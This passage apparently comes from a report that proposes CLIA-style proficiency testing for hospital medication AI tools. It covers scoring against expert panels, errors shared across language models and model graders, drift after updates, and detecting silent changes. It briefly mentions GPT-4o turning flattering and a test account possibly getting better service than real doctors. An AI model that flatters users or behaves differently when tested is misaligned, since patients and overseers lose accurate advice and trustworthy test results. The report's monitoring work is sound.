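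| 90% | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.002 |

The rule is good at catching a laboratory that gets half its results wrong, but one that gets a fifth wrong has about a five-in-six chance of getting through a year without attracting CMS's attention.

A fairly ordinary fault can put a laboratory in that middle range. Suppose a potassium analyser reads 0.2 too high on average, with random scatter of 0.1. About 84 percent of its results will be within the limit of 0.3, and the laboratory will pass about 82 percent of its rounds even though almost every patient's result is too high.

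Assuming independence is convenient but not very realistic, since a laboratory may run all five samples on the same morning with the same calibration. In the extreme case, all five results are acceptable or unacceptable together, and a laboratory that is right half the time would pass half its rounds instead of 19 percent. Laboratories can also learn from the direction of their errors. Miller and colleagues advise them to look for errors on the same side of the target, which suggest bias. The laboratory that reported 3.0, 3.7, 4.6, 5.1 and 6.2 scored 80 percent, but all five results were high, and the chance of that would be 1 in 32 if its analyser had no bias.

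### The 40 hospitals

A medication tool needs more cases than an analyser needs samples, partly because few hospitals have daily controls to catch what the round misses. The operator also has to decide what counts as a right answer. The naproxen rubric has 14 points, and a sensible pass mark would be 12 with no critical error. An answer would then fail if it missed either three-point criterion, stopping naproxen or calling rheumatology before Monday. Marking answers only as right or wrong loses some detail, so hospitals should also get their average points.

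Suppose the operator sends 100 cases instead of the earlier 50, and the 40 hospitals average 86 percent. If each case were an independent draw, the standard deviation of one hospital's score would be √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 100), or about 3.5 percentage points. Hospital B, where the tool has no access to recent laboratory results, scores 76 percent. Its z-score is (76 − 86) ÷ 3.5, or about −2.9, which is well past the warning line and just short of the action line.

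The next table shows how often a hospital with a true rate of 76 percent would cross each line in rounds of different sizes. The hours are based on eight hours to write each case and ten minutes to read each answer, with no help from software.

| Cases per round | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing −2 | Chance of crossing −3 | Expert hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 points | 55% | 20% | 733 |
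| 100 | 3.5 points | 79% | 45% | 1,467 |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 96% | 82% | 2,933 |

A first scheme could probably manage a hundred cases at most. With that many, a fault that lowers a hospital's score by ten points would still fall short of the action line more than half the time.

Sound hospitals will also cross these lines by chance. If the operator flags scores beyond 2 in either direction, it will flag about two of 40 sound hospitals per round on average, and at least one in most rounds. If it flags only scores beyond 3, it will flag one about every nine rounds. A score beyond −2 is therefore a reason to read the hospital's wrong answers, but weak grounds for accusing it of anything.

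The figure of 3.5 points is probably too large. It treats each case as an independent draw, but the hospitals are using the same product to answer versions of the same 100 cases. If the tool always gets 80 of them right, always gets 8 wrong, and gets the other 12 right half the time, the average is still 86. But sound hospitals would differ only on those 12 cases, so the standard deviation would be about 1.7 points, and Hospital B's z-score would be −5.8. The smaller standard deviation has a drawback that Miller and colleagues describe for precise methods. A hospital at 82 percent would also cross the warning line, even though its four extra mistakes might be harmless. The operator could keep 3.5 as the official figure and use a case-by-case comparison to look for smaller faults.

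Comparing a hospital with its peers is also the quickest way to find out what went wrong. All 40 hospitals use the same model and vendor's instructions, so an outlier most likely has a local fault, such as a missing data connection, an outdated policy or a changed setting. Suppose the 100 cases include 60 common questions and 40 dangerous ones. The average hospital gets 56 of the common ones right and Hospital B gets 55. On the dangerous ones, the average is 30 and Hospital B gets 21, a z-score of −3.3. If most of the extra misses are cases that depend on this week's creatinine, the IT department can start by checking the model's connection to lab results.

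Some outliers have other causes. The panel may not have allowed for a hospital's own safe policy, or a staff member may have pasted in the wrong question. The version identifier may show that the vendor updated one hospital before the rest. Unusually high scores are worth checking too. A hospital at 95 percent has a z-score of 2.6. It may have an excellent set-up that others could copy, or its test account may get better service than its doctors do.

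Once a scheme covers several vendors, the operator has to decide who counts as a peer. Laboratory schemes group participants by instrument and reagent because of matrix effects. Miller and colleagues give an example from a 2009 vitamin D survey by the College of American Pathologists, in which the averages of four peer groups ran from 51 to 120 nanograms per millilitre on a conventional sample but only from 24 to 30 on fresh-frozen serum. Scoring everyone against one overall average of the conventional sample would have failed many laboratories because of a fault in the sample.

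Language-model products have less claim to that protection. If the cases are good, a product that averages 72 percent is worse at them than one that averages 86, and a hospital that scores 72, like others using the same product, should not be reassured by a z-score of zero. Peer groups are still useful for locating faults, but the pass mark should be the same for every product. Nobody has established what that mark should be. CLIA's 80 percent is a convention for five samples. A better starting point might be the scores of a few hospital pharmacists who answer the same cases without the tool.

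### When every hospital is wrong together

Suppose an update to the foundation model makes the medication tool recommend 40 milligrams of enoxaparin for every patient, regardless of kidney function, and six of the 100 cases depend on getting that dose right. All 40 hospitals lose six points, and the average falls from 86 to 80. Every hospital's z-score stays about the same, so peer comparison cannot detect the error they all share.

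Laboratories have had the same problem. Miller and colleagues warn that agreement with a peer group may hide a manufacturer's mistake that affects all the calibrators supplied to a region. Westgard QC's *Could your laboratory catch this error?* describes a fault in one method that apparently lasted for years and affected both the Mayo Clinic and the University of Virginia Medical Center. Mayo estimated that the fault might be producing 50 false positives for every 1,000 patients tested. The usual checks, which compare a few patients' samples on the old and new batches of reagent, missed it.

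A reference answer from an expert panel catches the enoxaparin error, because all 40 hospitals lose the points. A target based on the participants' own consensus would hide it.

Products from different developers may not reliably expose each other's mistakes, because language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In a second set of 349 models and harder-to-guess questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may persist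 as models improve.

Newer models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, every model was wrong. A calculation from how often pairs of models fail together predicted 2.3 percent, so even a careful pairwise comparison understates how often all the models fail at once. When Chen put a set of graduate-level science questions in free-response form, the share that every model missed was 12.7 percent. Doctors' questions to a medication tool are also open-ended. However, 17 problems is a small number, and neither study used patients' charts.

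In medicine, models can agree on an answer for different reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical decisions and found that pairs gave the same answer 81 percent of the time but shared only about 9 percent of the clinical concepts they cited. That is a good argument for rubric criteria that require the reason, as the naproxen case does with kidney function and methotrexate. Two products may both refuse the naproxen when only one has identified those reasons.

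Shared errors also weaken the plan to have two unrelated models mark the plain facts and call in a person when they disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they do so at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

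If two graders each accept 10 percent of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 percent of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine leading models from seven families judging how pairs of sentences relate to each other. With that correlation, both graders would accept 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or 4.5 percent. In a round of 4,000 answers, 560 of them wrong, both would accept about 25 of the wrong ones, compared with about six if their errors were independent.

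Adding graders does not help much. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation count as only 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and Kohli's whole panel was no better than its best member. Choosing graders from different families helps a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activations, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 and pairs from the same family 0.36, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 8.9 and 9.8 percent respectively. A grader with a written rubric should do better than these judges, which had no answer key, but a person should still read a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree.

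When every hospital fails the same case, the operator should ask the panel to review the case before blaming the product. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a well-known benchmark that all 37 models missed, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. In two of them, the models were right but were marked wrong because of the answer format. In the other four, the models shared a convention that differed from the key's, such as giving an energy per mole instead of per gram. If the panel stands by its answer, the operator has found a shared error, which matters more than any single hospital's score.

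Real questions that have no reference answer can still be partly checked. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to a model separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. A hospital could ask the medication tool whether a patient can safely continue naproxen and, in a separate session, whether she should stop it. In the study's text answers, after the team corrected for models' habit of saying yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted. The check cannot catch a model that is consistently wrong, as in the enoxaparin case.

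### Answers that change from run to run

An analyser gives slightly different numbers when it measures the same tube twice, and a language model may give different recommendations when it gets the same question twice, because most products choose their words partly at random. CMS requires laboratories to test PT samples the same number of times as patients' samples, and this rule also suits language models. If doctors ask a question once, the hospital should ask each test question once and report the answer.

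Running each case once gives a fair estimate of a tool's average score but shows little about any particular case. If the tool gives a dangerous answer to the naproxen question one time in ten, a hospital that asks once will miss it nine times in ten. If 40 hospitals with the same product each run the case once, the chance that at least one gets the dangerous answer is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or over 98 percent. If the tool gives that answer only one time in 50, the chance is still 55 percent. Only the scheme's operator sees all 40 answers, so the operator has to look for the dangerous ones.

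A scheme can measure how much a single hospital's answers vary by hiding duplicates among the cases, as some laboratory schemes do with samples. Miller and colleagues describe a Dutch programme that sends 12 samples over the year and repeats earlier ones in the second half, which separates random scatter from steady bias. An AI round of 100 cases could include ten cases twice, under different names and in different weeks. If a hospital gets different verdicts on three of the ten pairs, its tool's advice depends partly on chance, even if its overall score is good.

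A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, or 59 percent, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) phrased 200 medical questions in five ways, and on 77 of them the model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option every time. Today's leading models would make far fewer such mistakes on exam questions. But a hospital that tests its tool by asking each question twice and comparing the replies measures only how much the answers vary.

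### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

Most CLIA scoring counts every miss equally, but the test for people who read cervical smears penalizes some misses more than others. On a ten-slide set, each correct reading scores 10 points, and the pass mark is 90. Calling a low-grade abnormality normal scores 0, so someone who does it once and gets the rest right scores 90 and passes. Calling a high-grade lesion or a cancer normal scores −5, so someone who makes that one mistake and gets the rest right scores 85 and fails.

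Bacteriology scoring penalises false positives. If a sample contains one organism that matters and the laboratory reports that organism plus another that isn't there, it scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 percent. Medication tools similarly tend to give one real warning among several needless ones, and a rubric that only rewards correct statements would never penalise this. The operator could deduct a point for each warning that the panel judges wrong, up to a cap so that a long answer doesn't lose all its points.

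For the medication tool, the simplest scheme would give each hospital three numbers: its score on common cases, its score on dangerous cases, and its count of critical errors, such as describing methotrexate as a daily drug. One confirmed critical error would fail the hospital for that round, much as a single mistake in matching blood fails a laboratory. The federal rules require firmer agreement on the correct answer in those high-stakes tests. For blood grouping, either all of the ten or more referee laboratories or 95 percent of participants must agree, while most tests require 80 percent agreement. An AI scheme should likewise count an error as critical only if the whole panel agreed beforehand that it was.

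Critical errors seem to be rare, which makes them hard to count. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) graded the reasoning errors of 17 models over 1,008 evaluations. Of the 93 errors, 27 were of low severity, 56 medium, 10 high and none critical. When critical errors are this rare, a round without any proves little. If a hospital's model gets through 40 dangerous cases without a critical error, the model's true rate of critical errors in such cases could still be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

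When errors are rare, the one-strike rule also passes or fails hospitals partly by chance. Suppose the tool makes a critical error at random in one of every 200 answers to dangerous cases. Each hospital has 40 such cases, so its chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18 percent. About seven of the 40 hospitals would fail the round and 33 would pass, although all use the same product and their patients face the same risk.

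To check for a one-off error, laboratories often measure the leftover sample again, and Miller and colleagues say that no corrective action is needed if the second result is fine. That reasoning does not suit a language model, because randomness is part of how it answers every patient, whereas a pipetting slip is an accident in one laboratory on one day. A second, correct reply to the methotrexate question shows only that the dangerous reply doesn't come up every time. The operator should first check whether the fault is local. If it isn't, the critical error should go on the product's record, and all 40 hospitals should hear about it, including the 33 that passed.

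## Testing often enough to catch a change in performance

How soon the operator should test again depends on what can change between rounds, how suddenly it can change, and how many answers it takes to detect the change.

### What can change

A new version of the foundation model is the closest thing to a new reagent lot. It comes from a supplier, takes effect on a particular day and reaches every customer. It might spot drug interactions better but stop lowering enoxaparin doses for patients with poor kidney function. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) warns that the companies hosting models replace them on their own schedules, so a clinical tool can change even when nobody has touched its code or data.

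The vendor can also reword the tool's instructions or add a filter, much as a technician might change an analyser's settings. If the vendor asks for shorter answers, the reply about naproxen may no longer include the advice to repeat a blood test. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of models' answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025. Companies could have caused that through training, instructions or filters. Doctors may not mind losing the disclaimers, but a rubric with no criterion for them would not have recorded the change.

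The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became overly agreeable and flattering. A medication tool with that fault might approve the naproxen because the doctor seemed to want it. The fault appeared in the chat product but not in the API, so an operator who sent test cases through the API would have missed it.

Most of the documents the tool retrieves belong to the hospital. If a pharmacy committee uploads a new policy on blood thinners and leaves the old one in the folder, the tool may quote whichever its search finds first. A laboratory could also have an outdated procedure manual on the bench, but somebody would probably notice if the old and new versions were both there.

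Slow changes in a hospital's patients resemble calibration drift in a laboratory instrument. A hospital that opens a kidney unit will use the tool for more patients with failing kidneys, and the tool's error rate may rise even if it handles each kind of question as well as before. Record formats can change overnight. If the laboratory switches from reporting creatinine in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, 1.5 becomes 133, and a tool set up for the old unit may misread it. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) lists similar local causes for imaging AI, such as new protocols and replaced devices.

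New medical guidance can make an answer wrong even when neither the tool nor the patients have changed. Doctors once recommended daily low-dose aspirin to many older adults to prevent a first heart attack, but American guidance now advises against starting it at age 60 or older. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were less accurate on more recent guidelines. Accuracy declined roughly linearly, with no sudden drop at the end of their training data, so a model's official cutoff date is a poor guide to which guidance it knows. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 questions whose correct answers had changed and found that several models still gave outdated answers.

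The operator's own answer key can go out of date too. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against Australian clinical policy, had to correct its key on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. It had stored every reply, so it could rescore that item without running the models again. A PT scheme should also store answers. If a score drops after a change to the key, the operator can then apply the new key to the old answers and see whether the tool changed.

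### What repeated tests have found

The best-known measurement of such a change, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, and 12.2 percent of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points even though 27.9 percent of its answers changed, so comparing average accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

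Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's score on questions that required several searches rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent, but the share of its computer programs that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent. The drop was largely due to formatting marks that the June version added around the code. With the marks removed, 70 percent of the June programs worked, against 52 percent of the March ones. An update to a better model could similarly break a hospital system that reads the dose from a fixed place in the tool's answer.

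The most useful clinical example covers 19 months. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, gave GPT-4 transcripts of calls to heart patients and asked whether each patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication. They used the same calls, from one hospital, on three dates:

| Date | Agreement with human reviewers | Events it caught | Non-events it got right |
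|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

The model got worse and then recovered between September 2023 and April 2025, so testing only in those two months would have suggested that nothing had happened. By the end, it missed more real events but raised fewer false alarms. In a medication tool, the same shift would mean fewer needless warnings and more missed dangers with no change in the overall score, which is another reason to report dangerous cases separately.

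*Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a 2026 review, found that newer versions generally did better than older ones, though the studies differed too much to pool. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 12 thyroid cases in April 2024 and again 11 months later. ChatGPT and Copilot each went from 8 to 10 answers in line with guidelines, and Gemini went from 5 to 6. ChatGPT changed 4 answers, Copilot 5 and Gemini 7, and some of the changes were for the worse.

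*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations in four countries, including those of 240 people who had put health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The researchers flagged 19.0 percent of this group's GPT-5 conversations and 27.8 percent of their GPT-5.1 conversations. They could not fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when the conversation took place, because newer models served later conversations.

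An update that improves a model's average score can still turn some right answers wrong. Engineers call these changes negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign in models' behaviour that worked everywhere for predicting which answers would flip, so a hospital has to run the test cases on the updated model to find them.

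### Drift or ordinary variation

Some of these changes may not be drift. Effraimidis and colleagues asked each question once on each date, and chatbots choose their words partly at random. Even without this randomness, identical requests can produce slightly different calculations, because a server processes them together with other users' requests and may send them to different hardware (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

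A model's total score can stay steady while its individual answers change. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* exam gave older models the same 335 questions five times. GPT-3.5 got 201 to 208 right each time but changed 21 to 33 percent of its answers from one attempt to the next. Newer models may be steadier. *AI in respiratory care* put 60 two-option questions to six current chatbots on each of seven days and found no trend over the week, with ChatGPT-5 getting 54 to 58 right. More reasoning does not always help, since *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy* found ChatGPT-5 less consistent with its earlier answers in its "thinking" mode than in its normal one.

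Testers can separate drift from random variation by measuring how much the same version's answers vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on survey questions, 27 percent of its answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran the March version twice, 2.8 percent of answers changed, and when they ran the June version twice, 7.0 percent changed, so most of the 27 percent was drift. A proficiency testing scheme can measure this run-to-run variation using the duplicate cases hidden in each round.

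Studies without a baseline are hard to interpret. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 51 multiple-choice questions at the start, after 15 days and after 180 days. It got 46, 47 and 43 right. Between day 15 and day 180, seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, at least seven of the ten would go from right to wrong about one time in six. On 51 true-or-false questions, GPT-4's score rose from 47 to 50 over the same six months.

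In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) showed three chatbots the same 300 X-rays twice, a month apart, with no new version announced in between. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83.0 to 77.8 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 46.3 to 54.9 percent. The team found no significant trend in either direction, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The team counted eight ChatGPT answers that changed from right to wrong and four that changed from wrong to right, a net loss of four, but a fall of 5.2 points would be a net loss of about 16. The study is therefore better evidence that the answers changed than of how much they changed.

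Coleman and Pencina (2025), in the Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, use this variability to decide which medical AI to monitor. They define unpredictability as different outputs for identical inputs, whether minutes or months apart, and would add surveillance only where unpredictable AI also poses a medium or high risk to patients. For AI that keeps learning after installation, the manufacturer would repeat its original test after one, three, six and twelve months and then yearly. For language models, whose variability is part of their design, hospitals would continuously monitor errors in real use and pool the counts in a shared registry.

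Coleman and Pencina consider a CLIA-type system for AI too costly for most hospitals, and object that validation at a single point in time misses faults that emerge later. Repeated rounds of testing largely answer the second objection. The proposal also has gaps, because a registry records only the errors that somebody recognises, and a manufacturer that repeats its own test already knows the answers. A tool that gives the same wrong enoxaparin dose every time would also pass a test for variability alone.

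### How many cases it takes

Suppose that 2 percent of the medication tool's answers contain a serious error, one that could injure a patient if a doctor acted on it, and that an update doubles the rate to 4 percent. An operator might accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of catching the change. If it already knows the 2 percent rate from long experience, the standard formula gives the number of cases:

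n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ 0.02]²

The operator needs about 390 cases to detect the change if the old rate is already known. If the operator has to estimate the old rate from an earlier round of the same size, each round needs about 900 cases, because both rates are uncertain. At eight hours per case, writing 390 cases would take 3,120 hours, not counting the time to read the answers.

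With 100 cases, a hospital expects two serious errors at the old rate and four at the new one. If the alarm is set at five or more, the hospital has only a 37 percent chance of catching the doubling in any one round. Even a year with no serious errors in 300 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent, which would mean two serious errors a day at 200 questions a day.

Forty hospitals produce 4,000 answers per round, all to versions of the same 100 cases. If the errors of different hospitals on the same case have a correlation of 0.2, the 4,000 answers carry as much information as 4,000 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 455, independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent is about 195. Sending different cases to different hospitals would help to detect a fault in the product but would make it harder to compare the hospitals.

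### Using the same cases again

Repeating the same cases, as laboratories do with patients' samples when a reagent lot changes, removes differences in difficulty between rounds. If changes in either direction were equally likely, five changed answers would all be new errors only one time in 32. If an update repairs no old errors and adds new ones in 2 percent of cases, about 340 cases, far fewer than 900, give an 80 percent chance of seeing at least five. If the update makes 3 percent of answers wrong and corrects 1 percent, the number needed rises to about 620. Ordinary variation also raises it, because it changes some answers in each direction.

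Repeating the same cases saves proportionally more when the change in performance is larger. To detect a fall in the average score from 86 to 80 percent, the operator needs about 480 fresh cases in each round. If it repeats the same cases, and the update changes 8 percent of the answers from right to wrong and corrects 2 percent, it needs about 170.

Leakage can cancel this advantage. Suppose the new foundation model was trained on half of the repeated cases and now answers all of those correctly. Its true rate of serious errors has doubled from 2 to 4 percent, but it makes serious errors on 4 percent of the cases it hasn't seen and on none of the rest. The overall rate on the test is still 2 percent, so the operator would conclude that nothing had changed.

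As a compromise, the operator would repeat cases only to check an update and write fresh ones for the regular rounds. It would publish each case a year late, so that the last year's 300 stay unpublished, and give hospitals confidential reports on their own mistakes. When the vendor prepares a new version, one hospital runs the 300 cases on it and compares the results with the old version's. Reading 300 new answers takes about 50 hours, against 1,467 for a full round. If the new version doubles serious errors without fixing any old ones, this check has about a 70 percent chance of detecting the increase. The operator should also compare scores on saved and fresh cases of similar difficulty, because a model that does much better on the saved ones has probably been exposed to them.

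### Calendar, trigger or control chart

A full round takes about four weeks to deliver and perhaps two more to mark. With three rounds a year, a fault that begins the day after one round closes will run for about 13 weeks before the next round opens and 19 weeks before the hospital gets its results. If the fault doubles the rate of serious errors from 2 to 4 percent, a hospital asking 200 questions a day would by then have had about 530 extra serious errors, though doctors would have caught some of them. Monthly rounds would shorten the wait but take about 17,600 expert hours a year instead of 4,400.

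Testing at each update works only if somebody knows about the update, and a vendor cannot give notice of changes it never hears about. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If the medication tool's model changed silently at that rate, the chance of at least one change between rounds would be about one in four. The rate varied widely, however. The team found no changes in 19 services run by OpenAI, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes involved models whose parameters are public. Two of the hosting companies that the team contacted replied that they could not share details.

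The method costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. It compares the model's probabilities from one day to the next, so it could detect a change within about a day. It works only where the host reveals probabilities, as 23 percent of the services reachable through one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change in the model visibly alters the spread of answers, then sends those inputs repeatedly. Neither method can show whether a change is good or bad for patients, but the operator could use either to decide when to run the 300 saved cases.

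A version log that records only a model's family name is not enough to date a change. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" covered several releases whose behaviour differed materially.

Regular small samples catch changes in performance that nobody announces. Suppose a pharmacist at each hospital reads 25 real answers a week, which takes about four hours. Every four weeks, the hospital adds the number of serious errors among those 100 answers to a running total, subtracts three, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It investigates when the total reaches four. This is a simple cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. If the hospital finds 4, 5, 3 and 5 errors in successive four-week periods, the total goes 1, 3, 3, 5, and the fourth result sets off the alarm. If the serious error rate stays at the old 2 percent, the chart gives a false alarm about once in seven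 years. If the rate rises to 4 percent, the chart gives an alarm after about 17 weeks on average.

Seventeen weeks is still slow, but the hospital can pool its answers with those of the other hospitals. The 40 hospitals read 1,000 answers a week and would expect 20 serious errors in them. An update that doubled the rate of serious errors everywhere would produce about 40, and an alarm set at 34 would go off in the first week about 85 percent of the time. The answers are to 1,000 different questions from real patients, so the overlap that weakens the pooled results of a round matters much less.

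*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes similar charts to track how often clinicians disagree, on audited cases, with software that marks clinical answers. A rise in disagreement may come from the clinical tool, the marking software or a different mix of patients, so an alarm should start a review of all three. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that marked essays and found that each made the marking measurably more severe or more lenient.

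The table shows approximately how long it takes to discover a fault that begins the day after a round closes. These times are based on three rounds a year, a two-week check of the saved cases, and the weekly reading described above.

| Fault | Rounds alone | Test at each update | Continuous checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced update doubles serious errors at every hospital | 19 weeks, if the round catches it | None if the check comes before release, otherwise 2 weeks | 1 week |
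| Silent model change with the same effect | 19 weeks, if the round catches it | 2 weeks, if a detector notices the change | 1 week |
| One hospital loses its connection to laboratory results | 19 weeks | No test takes place | 1 day, with daily control questions |
| Serious errors double at one hospital for a local reason | 48 weeks on average | No test takes place | 17 weeks on average |
| New guideline makes a common answer wrong | 19 weeks, if a case covers it | 2 weeks, if guidelines also trigger tests | Uncertain, since the pharmacist may not know the new guideline either |

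### A workable schedule

Three full rounds a year are probably enough if the scheme does not depend on them to catch sudden faults. Each round should include several cases on guidance that has changed in the past year or two. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a test built from 1,709 revised recommendations in clinical guidelines, and an operator could choose case topics from such revisions.

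Between rounds, the operator should run the saved cases before any change to the foundation model, the vendor's instructions or the way the tool searches the chart, and soon after any unannounced change or important new guideline. Monthly updates would require 12 of these checks a year, or about 600 hours of reading, which the vendor could reasonably pay for. Urgent safety repairs should go ahead and be tested afterwards.

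Any more frequent testing has to be done as internal quality control. Each morning, software at the hospital could send the live tool a question about an invented patient and check that the answer includes that day's creatinine. This check needs no expert and would have caught the missing laboratory results at Hospital B on the first day. A pharmacist who reads the tool's answers each week can catch faults that a fixed question would miss.

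Hospitals can also borrow a method that laboratories call patient-based quality control, which monitors patients' own results for shifts. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* reports that, for six tumour markers, a neural-network version reduced the number of patient results affected before an error was detected by an average of 62 percent compared with the traditional method. A hospital could similarly track the share of the tool's enoxaparin answers that mention kidney function. If the share is usually near 60 percent, a fall to 20 percent in one week would suggest a fault, without anyone having to mark the answers. The share can also shift when the patients change, for example when a kidney unit opens, so a shift is only a reason to investigate.

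*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests spreading the work by monitoring an ability that several tools share, such as summarising. In its example, pooled results from several tools would reveal a weakness that appears only when records exceed a certain length. Small hospitals will need this kind of sharing most. A hospital that cannot spare a pharmacist for four hours a week would still benefit from other hospitals' counts when a vendor's update goes wrong, but it would probably learn of a small fault in its own set-up from an incident report, after a patient had received the wrong dose.

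## Acting on a failed round, and running the scheme

American laboratories follow an established procedure after a failed round. It starts with the laboratory's own staff and very rarely ends with the loss of its certificate. Much of it would suit the medication tool, except when the fault is in the product itself, because CLIA gives CMS power over the laboratory but not over the company that made its analyser.

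### From a failed event to a lost certificate

After a failed event, the laboratory does most of the work itself. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, advises staff to check their quality control results and discuss the failure with the director. It leaves the director to decide whether to review the results of patients who had the test around that time and whether to ask the manufacturer for help.

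Olson notes in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today that clerical errors and missing data count like any other failure. In his example, a laboratory scores 20, 100 and 60 percent in three successive events. Two failures in three events make its performance "unsuccessful", despite the perfect score in the second.

Under the eCFR, CMS may respond to a first unsuccessful performance by ordering only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory cannot show that it has corrected the problem, or the laboratory has a poor record. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Available sanctions*, CMS can then suspend, limit or revoke the certificate. A limited certificate bars the laboratory from some tests but not others. CMS can also impose a correction plan or have state inspectors monitor the laboratory on site. Under the Code's *Additional sanctions*, it can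 also stop Medicare payment for one group of tests or for all tests.

When a laboratory keeps failing, New York, which runs its own federally approved laboratory programme, sends it either a two-week notification or an order to stop testing. According to the Wadsworth Center, the choice depends on the laboratory's past performance, the danger to patients and the cause of the failure.

A laboratory can appeal a CMS sanction to an administrative law judge, according to HHS. An accredited laboratory that appeals keeps its certificate until the judge decides, unless HHS finds an imminent and serious risk to health. Its Medicare payments, however, can stop at once. A suspension or limitation lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two testing events in a row to return.

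### How often CMS uses these powers

Inspectors cite laboratories for unsuccessful PT more often than for any other serious deficiency. Brandush (2024), in *CMS CLIA Update*, counted 1,538 such citations between October 2021 and September 2023 among the roughly 17,800 laboratories that CMS and its state agents inspect. If each citation went to a different laboratory, about 4 percent of these laboratories were cited each year on average.

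Few of these failures led to a laboratory losing the right to test. CMS's *CLIA Annual Laboratory Registry Overview*, which comes with the list of sanctions for 2025, names 48 laboratories whose certificates CMS limited for unsuccessful PT. That is roughly one in 700 of the about 33,700 laboratories that do enough complex testing to need inspection or accreditation. CMS usually also imposed a correction plan on these laboratories and stopped part of their Medicare and Medicaid payments. No laboratory on the list had its certificate revoked for failing PT. The revocations had other causes, such as uncorrected deficiencies or an owner whom CMS had barred from owning a laboratory. The list does not include orders for training alone, so their number is unknown.

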